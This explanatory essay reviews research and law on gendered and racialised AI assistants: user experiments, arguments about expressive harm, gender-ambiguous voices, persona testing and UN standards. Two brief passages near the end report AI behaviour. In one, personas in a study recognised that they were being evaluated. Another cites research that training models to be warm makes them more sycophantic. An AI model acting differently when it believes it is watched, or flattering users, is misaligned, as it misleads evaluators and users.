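In the sample as a whole, the virtual assistant's gender made no significant difference, but it did among women who had used the poorly performing male assistant, Charles. They chose a woman 73% of the time, compared with 44% for women who had used the poorly performing nameless assistant. A bad experience with a male machine seems to have put some women off choosing a man.

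Critics of female assistants predict a different result. People who had used the poor version of Jennifer chose a woman about as often as people who had used the poor nameless assistant. They should have avoided Mary and Elizabeth if users blamed women for a machine's mistakes, as UNESCO feared. Neither version of Jennifer significantly increased the demand for female assistants.

A critic could still object that being chosen as an assistant is not a compliment, and that women who chose Mary over Charles were putting another woman in a helper's role. The experiment cannot rule this out because assistant was the only job participants could fill. About 65% of all participants chose a woman, which fits social role theory, since people are used to seeing women do this kind of work. But everyone had used a virtual assistant first, so we can't tell whether the share would have been lower if they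 hadn't.

The result for Charles also needs to be replicated, because it comes from comparing only 52 women with 39. It was one of 12 such comparisons, made among women and men separately, and at least one of the 12 would reach a p-value this low (0.005) by chance about 6% of the time. The lack of an effect for Jennifer is uncertain too. In the regression for poor assistants, the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point decrease to a 15-point increase in the choice of women. The experiment also used ten rounds with a written name, which is very different from living with a talking assistant.

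Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect in their first experiment, when participants took a short version of the Implicit Association Test after the game to measure whether they associated women or men more closely with pleasant words. Among people who had used the virtual Jennifer, those who started with the good block were 46 percentage points more likely to favour women than those who started with the poor block. Among people who had used Charles, the effect was almost as large, but in favour of men. The researchers see this as evidence that first impressions of an assistant influence attitudes to its gender.

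If ten rounds of a card game could change attitudes that much, we would expect gender attitudes to be far less stable than they seem to be. The reported standard error for Jennifer is also oddly small. It is 1.6 percentage points in a group of 127 people, but comparing two halves of a group that size would normally give at least 6. Someone should recheck the calculation before critics or companies rely on it. Even if it is right, associating women with pleasant words is not the same as thinking that they belong in subordinate jobs, since people can be fond of those they expect to serve them.

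### Children and cartoon robots

Children know fewer people than adults do, so a robot could have more influence on their ideas about men and women. In *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, Song-Nichols and Young (2020) tested for this influence in 45 children aged six to eight, recruited at playgrounds and childcare centres in a large city in the western United States. Each child watched a cartoon of about 90 seconds that introduced three female robots. For one group, the robots were a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with interests such as fixing cars. For the other, they were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with interests such as baking cookies.

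Before and after the cartoon, the children answered 36 questions about who should do various jobs and activities, such as whether only men, only women or both should be florists. At first, 46% of answers in both groups were stereotyped. This fell to 41% among children who saw the truck driver and her colleagues, and rose to 52% among those who saw the house cleaner and hers. Each change is about two answers out of 36.

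The children seem to have applied what they saw to people as well as robots, because the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left out questions about robots' jobs. It also remained when they left out the jobs and activities shown in the cartoons, so the children did more than memorise specific examples, such as a female robot secretary.

This is better evidence for the critics' claim than the card game, but it doesn't show that robots have a special influence. No group watched the same cartoon with human characters, and Song-Nichols and Young acknowledge that any cartoon figure with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. They cite one study in which messages such as "boys like dolls" reduced children's stereotypes about toys, and another in which watching less than three minutes of a television series with a genderless android reduced stereotyping about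 jobs and activities.

The critics' argument may hold even if robots have no special influence on children. If children learn from every example they see, an assistant in the kitchen is one more example. But the cartoons explicitly described each robot's job, hobbies and character, while a smart speaker mostly plays songs and sets timers. The children also answered the same questions twice within a few minutes, so some may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. Song-Nichols and Young do not expect such a short cartoon to have lasting effects.

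Leaving out a robot's name and pronoun may not prevent children from learning such lessons. MIT Media Lab's *Robots, Gender, and the Design of Relational Technology* suggests that children will probably treat a robot like a girl if it acts like a stereotypical girl, even if nobody calls it one. The post adds that teaching children about gender stereotypes at the same time might change this.

### Giving orders and good manners

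Some parents worry that children who give Alexa orders will become rude to people. Elder notes that Amazon responded with a children's edition that rewards polite requests. This shows that parents were concerned, but not that any child had become ruder. To find out, researchers would have to compare how children with and without such a device at home speak to other people.

For adults, Elder discusses several accounts by journalists, which support different conclusions. Rachel Withers wrote that she would not date men who yell at Alexa, because how they treat it reveals their character. But if a man's treatment of Alexa only reveals that he is already sexist, the device has not made him worse. Emily Dreyfuss enjoyed screaming at Alexa because, unlike her toddler, it could not be hurt. Greg Morril, whom Dreyfuss interviewed, stopped shouting at the device partly because doing so felt no different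 from yelling at a person.

Morril's wife, Catesby Holmes, had asked him to stop shouting at Alexa. She knew that Alexa had no feelings, but the shouting made her as anxious as a real quarrel would. His behavior toward Alexa upset her without spilling over into how he treated her. This harm is much narrower than a change in how men treat women, and it would be much the same if Alexa had a man's voice.

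Neither Yang and colleagues nor Song-Nichols and Young followed anyone beyond a single session. Critics' feedback claim is about years of daily use in millions of homes, and these experiments do not test it at that scale. Small effects could build up over years or disappear as people meet real women and men in many different jobs.

Any such effect would also be hard to separate from other causes of inequality. University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) cites a survey of more than 200 senior women in Silicon Valley, 65% of whom had experienced unwanted sexual advances from a supervisor. The survey was done in 2015, when Alexa was about a year old, so assistants can hardly explain the result.

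### The case for expressive harm

Critics who object to a design's message can accept all these doubts. Sparrow finds it plausible that representing people as slaves expresses disrespect for them whether or not it affects anyone's behaviour, but does not argue the point at length. The full argument needs five premises:

1. A humanlike service agent depicts a kind of person, such as a young woman.
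2. It depicts that person as ranking below the user, or it leaves some group out of a role that people respect.
3. Because the group has long held a low rank in society, the depiction conveys that this rank is natural or deserved.
4. Conveying this in public wrongs the members of the group, even if nobody treats them any worse as a result.
5. The maker could have chosen another design, and is responsible for what this one conveys.

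If all five are true, the maker has wronged the group whatever the spillover experiments find.

The first premise is more convincing for some products than for others. Elder reports that a Google designer imagined the company's assistant as a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, who has a history degree and enjoys kayaking. UNESCO found that scripts for male versions of assistants used more exact quantities, while scripts for female versions used more personal pronouns and more words such as "some" and "a few". Writers who make these choices are creating a female character, while a satnav that reads out street names in a woman's voice portrays much less of one.

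For the second premise, *The Smart Wife* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2021) argues that the main model for digital helpers is the white, middle-class, nurturing American housewife of the 1950s, who kept a spotless home. *Male-Order Brides* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2020), an extract from the book, describes the traditional wife as dying out in society but making an "enthusiastic comeback" as feminised AI. A housewife does much of a servant's work without pay, though she is not quite a servant. Strengers and Kennedy also write that these devices re-inscribe outdated stereotypes, which could mean that the devices express the stereotypes or that they strengthen them. Only the second claim needs evidence about users.

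The second premise also concerns who is missing from these designs. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that Western culture imagines intelligent machines as White because it associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people. They add that a white robot servant lets White people imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it, even as servants. Their evidence comes from robots, voice assistants, films and two Google image searches.

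A simpler explanation is that White designers make machines that look like themselves. Cave and Dihal think this is not enough, because White authors have often given aliens the features of other races, such as the East Asian features of Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. But aliens in these stories come from somewhere else, whereas the heroes' own society builds the robots. An author might therefore make robots look like the heroes without believing that White people are more intelligent.

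The third premise depends on history. *Surrogate Humanity* (Atanasoski and Vora, 2019) describes robots and AI as surrogates for human workers in a labour system that racism and patriarchy have shaped. On this view, a robot takes over a position that society created for certain people, so it could convey a message about them even if it has no face or voice. If this view is right, a company cannot avoid the problem merely by changing a robot's voice or colour.

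### Can a message wrong people by itself?

The fourth premise is the most controversial. Suppose a shop puts up a sign that insults a minority, and every customer ignores it. Many people would still say that the shop has wronged that minority. But they may think so because such signs usually hurt someone who reads them or encourage someone who agrees. A person who judges actions only by their consequences would say that a sign with no effects wrongs nobody.

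Elder defends a related idea using the Confucian concept of *li*, which covers etiquette as well as ritual. People show respect through shared conventions, such as greetings and thanks, and often could not show it without them. If so, abusing something that stands for a woman can be disrespectful by convention, even if it doesn't make the user more sexist. Elder thinks this gives grounds for criticising the designs without predicting how users will behave. However, *li* is also supposed to form people's character, so the account still relies partly on claims about cause and effect.

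The premise also leaves open how serious the wrong is. It seems serious in the case of Westinghouse's Rastus robot, which caricatured a Black servant in front of crowds. A cheerful female voice that reads out recipes does much less wrong, if it wrongs anyone, and a company might reasonably weigh that against its customers' preferences.

The fifth premise is easiest to defend when a company acted deliberately. Cave and Dihal retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about a man who worked on speech recognition for Siri. While his team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, he asked about African American English, and his boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". In another of Benjamin's examples, a Black computer scientist gave his own app a White voice so as not to "create friction". His choice was also deliberate, but he may have been adapting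 to his customers' prejudice rather than expressing his own.

Sparrow notes that when people see a race in a robot that its engineers never intended, the engineers face the same question of responsibility as authors and artists, who cannot fully control how the public interprets their work. It seems fair to hold a company responsible for an interpretation it could have foreseen, but less fair for one only a specialist would think of.

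Cave and Dihal list three harms from portraying AI as White, all mainly about what the portrayals cause rather than what they express. The portrayals may reinforce the association between Whiteness and intelligence, and so influence who applies for jobs in AI and who gets them. They may place machines above people of colour, so that decision-makers trust a machine over a person. And they may focus the debate about automation on White middle-class men. Cave and Dihal say these suggestions need further investigation. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that people judge machines less competent than humans who perform equally well.

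### Whose interpretation counts?

Scholars who broadly agree can still interpret the same machine in opposite ways. Cave and Dihal see Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator as a hyper-masculine White man, whose whiteness marks him as a worthy opponent. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, a reply to their paper, sees him as a "dark" figure who threatens a white mother and her child. Park also notes that 14 of the top 18 robots in one of Cave and Dihal's image searches look like pensive men, while commercial products tend to be sociable and feminine. Whiteness is therefore associated with different traits in the pictures and the products, and some white robots in films are not intelligent at all.

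If a machine's message depends on the audience, it is unclear which message its maker is responsible for. Critics of these designs could answer that meaning depends on shared conventions, not on each person's private impression. In some societies, for example, pink suggests femininity to most people, even if some individuals miss the association. This is a good answer, but it requires critics to show that many people understand a design as they do, even if they don't have to show that it changes behaviour. The evidence for such a shared understanding is fairly good for a woman's voice but much weaker for white plastic.

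Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's view altogether because it considers AI essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This misses Cave and Dihal's point. They are writing about how people portray intelligent machines, and the robot on a book cover has a colour even if the calculations behind AI don't.

### No woman inside the speaker

Another objection is that Alexa is not a woman, so we can learn nothing about women from its obedience. This is a good reply to the claim that users wrong Alexa, but a weak one to the argument above, which concerns the people a design depicts, because a depiction can insult people even when they are absent.

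The objection is stronger against the second premise. A woman who obeys every order gives up her own wishes, but a smart speaker has none to give up. Users who keep this in mind may see a machine doing its job rather than a woman accepting a low rank. But a critic could reply that a female character is offensive precisely because she has no wishes of her own. Which side is right probably depends on how much of a character the company has created. The objection works better for a voice that reads out street names than for the young woman from Colorado.

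### When leaving a group out is also a wrong

If companies removed every agent that resembles a woman or a person of colour, they would no longer depict these groups as servants, but they could also exclude them. Sparrow sees this dilemma for robots, and it is a problem for the expressive argument too. If a brown robot butler insults brown people and a white one excludes them, both are objectionable under that argument, and it gives designers no reason to choose either.

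Sparrow's remarks about roles suggest a partial solution, which is to mix robots' colours within each job. Making all educational robots White and all shoeshine robots Black would be worse, because it would link race to rank. Strengers and Kennedy want society to value femininity more highly, rather than have designers abandon it. That would be hard to achieve by removing women's voices from technology.

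Park doubts that greater diversity is enough. The robot Bender in the cartoon *Futurama* comes from Mexico and drinks, gambles and smokes, so casting a Mexican actor instead of a white one would leave the stereotype in place. The television series *Westworld* and *Humans* show machines of several races as servants, but Park thinks they criticise this arrangement, because the machines come to remember their abuse and rebel. The same appearance can therefore mean opposite things in different stories. A household robot comes without a story that criticises its role, so a company that gives it brown skin can't count on buyers to take its appearance as criticism.

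Sparrow suggests avoiding this problem by making robots in colours that no human skin has, but thinks people might still see any non-white humanoid in a service role as Black or Brown, because robots have long been associated with slaves. The experiments on robot colours and jobs found that silver and teal robots were popular, but did not measure what race, if any, people saw in them.

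## Which design changes help, and what do they cost?

No tested design change removes stereotypes altogether. The best evidence supports voices pitched between the usual male and female ranges. They make people less likely to give a robot a gender, but most listeners still hear them as leaning male or female, and many like them less than ordinary voices. Letting users choose costs a company little, but the outcome then depends on their preferences. Making an agent less human may make users trust it less.

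### How to make an ambiguous voice

A gender-ambiguous voice is one that listeners can't easily place as a man's or a woman's. If they don't hear a woman, they should have less reason to apply stereotypes about women. Designers mainly adjust the voice's pitch and its formants, which are resonances of the throat and mouth that give vowels their sound. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) gives average pitches of 100–120 hertz for men and 200–220 for women, with an ambiguous zone at about 145–165. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so their formants are lower, by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. Raising the pitch of a man's voice without changing the formants may just make it sound like a man with a high voice.

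The best-known gender-ambiguous voice is Q, which the creative agency Virtue, Copenhagen Pride and several partners launched in March 2019. In *Project Q*, Julie Carpenter, the project's research adviser, writes that sound engineers first recorded and blended the voices of six people of various gender identities. More than 4,600 people who defined themselves as non-binary, in Denmark, Britain and Venezuela, then rated successive versions. They preferred a single human voice that the engineers had modulated to 145–175 hertz. Half could not tell its gender, and the rest were evenly split between hearing it as male and hearing it as female.

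The agency's award entry, Love the Work's *The Genderless Voice*, gives a slightly more favorable account, citing two dozen speakers and a "majority" of listeners who heard Q as neutral. Even one half may overstate how many people in the general public would hear Q as neutral, because non-binary listeners may be more willing than others to call a voice ambiguous. Q was also not yet a product. Dezeen's *Q is the world’s first gender-neutral voice technology* noted that nobody had developed the AI needed to use it in practice.

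Later methods go beyond pitch. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) criticises Q for leaving "ambiguous" undefined, and combines a woman's speaking style with a man's timbre at a pitch on the boundary between male and female voices. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues (2022) generated new voices in several languages. Listeners found these voices more gender-ambiguous than a baseline voice, regardless of the listener's gender or native language.

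### What listeners hear

Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested whether people hear a gender-ambiguous voice as ambiguous or assign it a gender from the context. They had 343 German speakers listen to an assistant called Kim, a name that Germans give to both girls and boys. Kim had a male, female or ambiguous voice and talked about aeroplanes, love or penguins.

Only 20% of those who heard the ambiguous voice chose the midpoint of a five-point scale, an option that also covered "I cannot judge". 46% heard the voice as more or less male and 34% as more or less female. The average rating was 2.82, close to the midpoint of 3, but a voice that half of listeners heard as a man and half as a woman could also average 3. Still, most people who heard a gender chose "rather male" or "rather female", while about 90% of those who heard the ordinary voices chose an end of the scale. Replacing a female voice with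 this one would therefore reduce the share of people who hear a woman from nearly everyone to about a third.

Kim's topic made no significant difference to the gender people heard. However, listeners who considered their topic feminine heard a more feminine voice than those who considered it masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that people use their perception of the context to judge the gender of an ambiguous voice. The influence could also run the other way. Participants rated both the voice and the topic after listening, so those who heard a woman may then have found the topic more feminine.

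The ambiguous voice also had a small drawback. Listeners rated it lower on agentic traits (2.97 out of 5) than the female (3.25) or male (3.21) voice, though only the difference from the female voice was statistically significant.

A gender-ambiguous voice can partly offset a robot's other gender cues. In *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*, Torre, Lagerstedt and colleagues (2023) showed 111 people videos of robots with stereotypically masculine or feminine bodies and jobs. People gendered the robots less when they had an ambiguous voice. De Cet's thesis, *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think* (2026), adds that the voice did not make the robots less trustworthy or more uncanny.

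De Cet also had people sketch a robot after hearing it speak. They were less likely to give it a gender if its voice was gender-ambiguous, even when it worked as a security guard or a secretary. Several still drew a man when the robot with that voice was a tour guide, a job with no strong gender stereotype. In a follow-up, people built robots from ready-made parts, and those who had heard the ambiguous voice used fewer gendered parts but also fewer humanlike ones. The voice may therefore reduce gendering partly by making a robot seem less like a person.

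These experiments measured whether people gave the robot a gender, not how they treated it. De Cet leaves the question of whether an ambiguous voice reduces stereotyping to future research, but summarises one encouraging study by Längle and colleagues. Listeners in that study did not attribute stereotypically masculine or feminine traits to a non-binary voice, even though it often sounded slightly masculine.

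Ambiguous voices might also make non-binary people feel represented, but the current ones don't do this reliably. In *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025), 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in Britain rated six such voices, and the non-binary listeners trusted them less than the men or women did. The voice with the lowest trust ratings overall was Sam, which Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues had developed with non-binary and transgender people (*Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century*). Non-binary people had rated Sam highly in an earlier survey, but that survey compared it only with a masculine and a feminine voice.

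### Letting the user choose

A set-up screen lets customers, rather than the company, choose an assistant's voice. Before Apple introduced one, Siri's default voice was female in 17 of its 21 languages, according to *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021). The screen's effect depends on which voices people choose. In *Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (2026), 53.8% of participants wanted a female voice for an assistant that responds to risky driving, 30.0% wanted a male voice and 16.2% wanted a robotic one.

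Other evidence suggests a more even split. In a survey of 1,010 people by Danielescu and colleagues, men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one, while roughly a quarter to a third had no preference. People without a preference may take the first voice listed, so the order matters too.

Letting customers choose a voice shifts some of the responsibility to them. Someone who picks a woman's voice because they think helpers should sound like women is acting on a stereotype that the company did not impose. But the company still decides which voices to offer. When Ross and colleagues selected the most popular voices in ElevenLabs' catalogue, the top female voice was "The tech expert" in the "informative" category and "The Parisian temptress" in the "flirt" category. A customer who wants a woman's voice therefore gets a very different character depending on which list the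 company shows. A choice screen also doesn't help people who never see it, such as children in the household.

Assigning voices at random, as Google did in nine countries, avoids relying on users' preferences, at least until they start switching, but some users begin with a voice they like less. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) mentions this proposal but notes that voice is not the only cue to an assistant's gender.

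*Mind the Style* (2026) recommends letting users control a chatbot's style themselves. It found no significant evidence that the effect of a friendly style depends on the user's gender. A company that chose the style based on gender, for instance by giving women a friendlier chatbot, would apply a stereotype to the customer as well as to the machine.

### Is neutral really neutral?

Making robots silver or teal is an easy remedy, since people choosing between robot colours picked one of these two about half the time. But people may assume that a design without obvious markers of race or gender is White or male. Nobody has shown this for silver or teal robots, but there are signs of it in voices and text. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research by Holliday in which listeners mostly heard Siri's older voices as White. Two newer voices, which Apple added for diversity, sounded Black to about half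 of listeners and White to the other half.

For text, the best evidence comes from *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), in which 1,060 Americans each had five short chats with a language model. The researchers told the model how to present itself, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). When they asked for "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated it 2.73 on average, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, so an instruction like this gets fairly close to neutral. But Fadaei and colleagues caution that a model told to be neutral may differ from one given no instructions about gender.

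The subjects the chatbot covered also affected how people perceived its gender. One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it had information about mixed martial arts. Companies can remove names and pronouns more easily than subjects that people associate with men or women.

Gender-neutral faces seem to help little. In *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026), 359 people rated masculine, feminine and neutral avatar faces on traits such as likeability and agency. The avatar's gender alone made no significant difference to the ratings, so a neutral face had no stereotype to remove. Non-binary participants rated all three kinds of face lower than men and women did. The researchers recommend offering a range of gendered appearances instead of searching for a neutral one.

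### Casting against the stereotype

A company could instead give a woman's voice to its tax adviser and a man's to its housekeeping robot. Social role theory implies that such examples should weaken stereotypes. The cartoon of a female robot truck driver and her colleagues slightly reduced stereotyping among young children, but there is no comparable evidence for adults who use a product every day.

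The main risk is that people accept the agent less readily. Reina and colleagues describe a study by Tay and others of 198 people in Singapore. Participants felt more comfortable with a security robot that looked masculine and a cleaning robot that looked feminine. But Reina and colleagues also cite Bryant and others, who warn that matching a robot's gender to its job doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. If so, a mismatch may reduce acceptance only slightly once people have seen the robot work.

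The drawbacks probably vary with the customers. In research by Nomura and Suzuki, also cited by Reina and colleagues, people with stronger stereotypes were more likely to associate female-looking robots with care and customer service, but nurses and counsellors relied less on gender. Hospital staff might therefore be more receptive than the public. Countries may also differ. In *Do Your Expectations Match?* (De Cet, Cvajner and colleagues, 2024), Swedish participants suggested gender-neutral robot voices to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, while Italians took the opposite view.

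Having a robot argue against stereotypes is riskier than giving it an unexpected job, such as making a female robot an engineering assistant, because a sceptical listener can reject the argument. Galatolo and colleagues had 400 people watch robots talk about the shortage of women in science and engineering or about how few men take parental leave. According to Reina and colleagues, female robots were less credible, especially to men, when they challenged stereotypes about women.

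### Making the agent less human

The most direct remedy is to remove the human features from which people infer a gender or race. Two experiments cited by Reina and colleagues suggest this can work. Steinhaeusser and others gave the robot Nao a male, female or neutral voice and found no significant effect on people's attitudes, possibly because Nao does not look very human. Ye and others found that customers judged male robots more harshly than female ones after a service failure, particularly if the robot looked more human. A less human shape is not enough on its own, though, because most people assigned a race even to Nao when researchers coloured it like human skin.

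A company might lose trust. The table shows how listeners in *Hearing Ambiguity* rated the six ambiguous voices on seven-point scales. Aversion means finding a voice scary, annoying or frustrating.

| Voice | Accent | Pitch (hertz) | Humanlike | Trustworthy | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | American | 143 | 1.84 | 3.72 | 4.46 |
| Can_1 | American | 138 | 2.09 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Can_2 | American | 158 | 2.73 | 4.26 | 3.66 |
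| Mini | Indian | 249 | 2.75 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Blue | American | 174 | 3.38 | 4.47 | 3.44 |
| Fable | British | 124 | 5.42 | 5.34 | 2.13 |

Trust rose with human-likeness for every voice except Mini, but there were only six voices, and they differed in other ways. Fable was the only one with a British accent, and the listeners were British, a problem De Cet and colleagues acknowledge. Fable's pitch is also just above the average for men, so some listeners may have liked it because it sounded like an ordinary man.

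Martin and Mason found that people feel attached to gendered products, so a plainer agent would probably also lose some of that attachment. The loss matters more for a companion app than for a bank's chatbot, whose customers mostly want to finish quickly. People can also rely on machines they don't find especially likeable, as they did in the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. And a less humanlike chatbot might attract less abuse, if the pattern in the Cleverbot conversations holds for newer products.

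Some users already treat a humanlike assistant as a thing. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study by Fortunati and others in which half the participants talked about Alexa without gendered words, despite its female voice and name. Another 15% used gender-neutral language. Removing the female voice might change little for these people.

### One team's decision about a female voice

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a team that had to choose between some of these remedies while designing an AI agent to facilitate live and hybrid events. After the team had settled on a male persona and voice, a faculty member asked whether it could also offer a female voice.

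The simplest solution was a switch that changed only the voice. Brennan and Cheong object that gender would then be the only difference between the two agents, so event organisers would be choosing between a man and a woman for the role. People might also believe that the two had different personalities even though they behaved identically.

The team proposed making the second agent a separate character with its own personality. This carries the opposite risk, because designers who make the female character warmer or more deferential write the stereotype into its behaviour. Brennan and Cheong cite research showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a warmer character might also be less reliable.

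A team that asks only for a female facilitator may get a stereotyped one without intending to. When Fadaei and colleagues told models to be feminine, the models wrote longer messages with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", which some participants found infantilising.

Brennan and Cheong's objection to the switch seems too strong here. Facilitating an event involves some authority, so if the agent had only a male voice, every session would have a male-sounding leader. A switch would let organisers choose a woman's voice without making the agent more deferential.

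The team could also separate gender from personality by writing two characters and offering each in both voices, much as Amazon lets Alexa+ users combine any manner with any voice. An organiser could then choose a livelier host without having to choose a woman. The team would have to test four combinations instead of two. Brennan and Cheong present a case study, not an experiment, so they have no data on what organisers would have chosen.

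### Testing a persona before release

A team can test whether a gender cue matters by changing only that cue. Brennan and Cheong suggest testing the agent itself first, which requires no human participants. The team writes two versions of the persona's description that differ only in the cue, such as the name Johan or Johanna, and gives the agent the same prompts with each version. Brennan and Cheong use 15 prompts covering situations such as emotional support and ethical judgement, and score the answers on five scales, including one from collaborative to authoritative.

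None of the five scales directly measures warmth or deference, so a team concerned about stereotypes should add measures of both. It should also include prompts in which the user disputes a correct answer or insults the agent, because a deferential persona may otherwise seem no different from a confident one.

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one pair of answers is weak evidence. In Brennan and Cheong's first trials, each character answered every question once, in one long conversation, and many recognised that they were being evaluated. The researchers now use a fresh session for each question and repeat it several times. A team could also compare Johan with a second copy of Johan. If Johan and Johanna differ no more than the two Johans do, the name has probably not changed the agent's behaviour.

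The next step is to test how people treat the agent by randomly assigning users to a male or female voice. Both voices should read the same prewritten answers, so that the agent's behaviour can't differ. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* shows how to prepare the voices. Mahmood and Huang made candidates for an ambiguous voice by raising a masculine voice and lowering a feminine one by two or three semitones. They then ran two pilot studies to choose the best candidate and check that people heard the intended gender in every voice across stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral tasks.

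The team should test more than one voice of each gender, because two voices may also differ in accent, as they did in the experiment by Hackney and colleagues. Besides asking users what they think, the team should measure behavior, such as how often users interrupt, follow advice, give up or become abusive.

Comparing rates of rare behaviour requires a large trial. If 5% of conversations with one voice included abuse and 7% with the other, a trial would need about 2,200 conversations for each voice, all with different users, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories could run one that large, but a company with a popular product could do it as a limited trial before the full release.

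If users treat the two voices differently even though the answers are identical, the team would have to change the voice, for example to an ambiguous one, and run the test again. Rewriting the persona to remove a stereotype won't solve the problem, because the words did not cause it.

It should also test the version it deploys. When Brennan and Cheong's research assistant moved to a new development environment, three new personas, apparently written by an AI tool, replaced three of its original six. Several of the new ones paired ethnically coded names with stereotyped roles, such as a technology critic with an East Asian name.

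## What do standards and laws require?

None of the main laws on AI or equality stops a company from giving its assistant the voice and manner of an obliging young woman. The text that addresses such personas most directly, a 2019 UNESCO report, is not binding. The binding rules mostly require companies to disclose that an agent is a machine, or they protect its users from unequal treatment. No court or regulator is known to have applied any of these rules to an agent because of its apparent gender, race or rank.

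| Text | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO report (2019) | Nobody | Assistants' female voices and their replies to abuse |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Nobody | Gender stereotyping in AI systems in general |
| UN women's convention, Article 5 | States that have joined | Stereotyped roles in general |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | Risky uses of AI, and disclosure that an agent is AI |
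| EU equality directives | Businesses, through national law | Unequal treatment of customers |
| California and New York companion laws | Companies | Disclosure and users' safety |
| IEEE 7003 and BS 8611 | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Bias and ethical risks in general |

### UNESCO's report on female assistants

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, wrote *I'd Blush If I Could* with the EQUALS Skills Coalition. The report is about the gap in digital skills between women and men, and part of it criticizes assistants. It described the four main assistants of the time as "exclusively female or female by default", according to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*.

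Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists the harms described in the UN report. One is that a synthetic woman has to refer questions to "higher (and often male) authorities". This complaint has received less attention than the fear that users will become rude. It reasonably described assistants that read out search results, but it fits less well now that assistants run on language models and usually answer questions themselves.

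UNESCO blamed the bias on "stark gender-imbalances" in education and the technology industry, as UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports. Women made up only 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers, according to SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because women as well as men say in surveys that they prefer female synthetic voices. A team with more women could have read the same market research and picked the same voice. But such a team might have objected sooner to an assistant that flirted with people who insulted it.

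UNESCO advised companies and governments to stop making assistants female by default, explore a neutral "machine gender" and program assistants to discourage gender-based insults. It also wanted assistants to say at the start that they are machines, as Real Homes' *Female AI voices on smart speakers reinforce gender stereotypes says study* notes.

Companies have followed this advice unevenly. Apple and Google gave up the single female default in many places, while Amazon kept it. Many firms also stopped labelling voices "female" and "male", according to Blakemore. It is hard to say how much UNESCO influenced these changes. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reports that Apple had already changed Siri's reply to sexist insults after a journalist's tests in 2017, and that UNESCO welcomed the change as a first step.

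### What governments agreed in 2021

In November 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a formal agreement but not a treaty. Under its gender chapter, states should ensure that "gender stereotyping and discriminatory biases are not translated into AI ...". This wording is broad enough to cover a servile female persona, but the chapter is mostly about women's education, careers and businesses and does not mention voices, names or defaults. The chapter on culture does mention voice assistants, but as a possible threat to endangered languages and local dialects.

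Other chapters more directly address the subject, calling on governments to make AI developers disclose and combat stereotyping in the outcomes of their systems, "whether by design or by negligence". Writing a ditzy secretary into a chatbot's instructions is stereotyping by design. A company is arguably negligent if it asks a language model for an Asian assistant and doesn't notice that the assistant has become more submissive.

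Under the Recommendation, users should also be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, and to ask for a human instead. It calls for guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people, and for research on how long-term contact with AI changes people's habits. Five years later, there is still hardly any such research on gendered assistants.

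### The duty to act against stereotyped roles

The UN women's convention (CEDAW) is binding on the states that have joined it, which number 189 according to *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026). Article 5 of the UN's published text requires them to take "all appropriate measures" to change patterns of conduct, with the aim of eliminating practices based on the idea that either sex is inferior or on "stereotyped roles for men and women".

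Article 5 of the UN convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) requires governments to take "appropriate measures" against practices based on stereotyped roles for men and women. A critic could call the female assistant such a practice. But governments have a lot of freedom to choose the measures, so one could run a campaign in schools and leave smart speakers alone. A customer also cannot use Article 5 to sue Amazon in an American court, because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

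The committee that monitors the convention has begun to apply Article 5 to AI. In October 2026 it adopted General Recommendation No. 41, on gender stereotypes. General recommendations interpret the convention and are not binding, but they can change what states are expected to do. For example, the convention did not originally mention violence against women, but Ortego recounts how the committee later interpreted such violence as a form of discrimination.

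The March 2026 draft of the CEDAW Committee's *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026) lists speech AI and robotics among the technologies in which stereotypes are prevalent. It calls on governments to regulate businesses that promote stereotypes and to adopt AI rules that require companies to prevent and redress them. It does not mention an assistant's voice or persona. Scholars and campaigners commented on the draft in *Legal Experts' Opinion on Draft GR 41 on Gender Stereotyping* (2026), and the committee may have changed the wording before adopting it.

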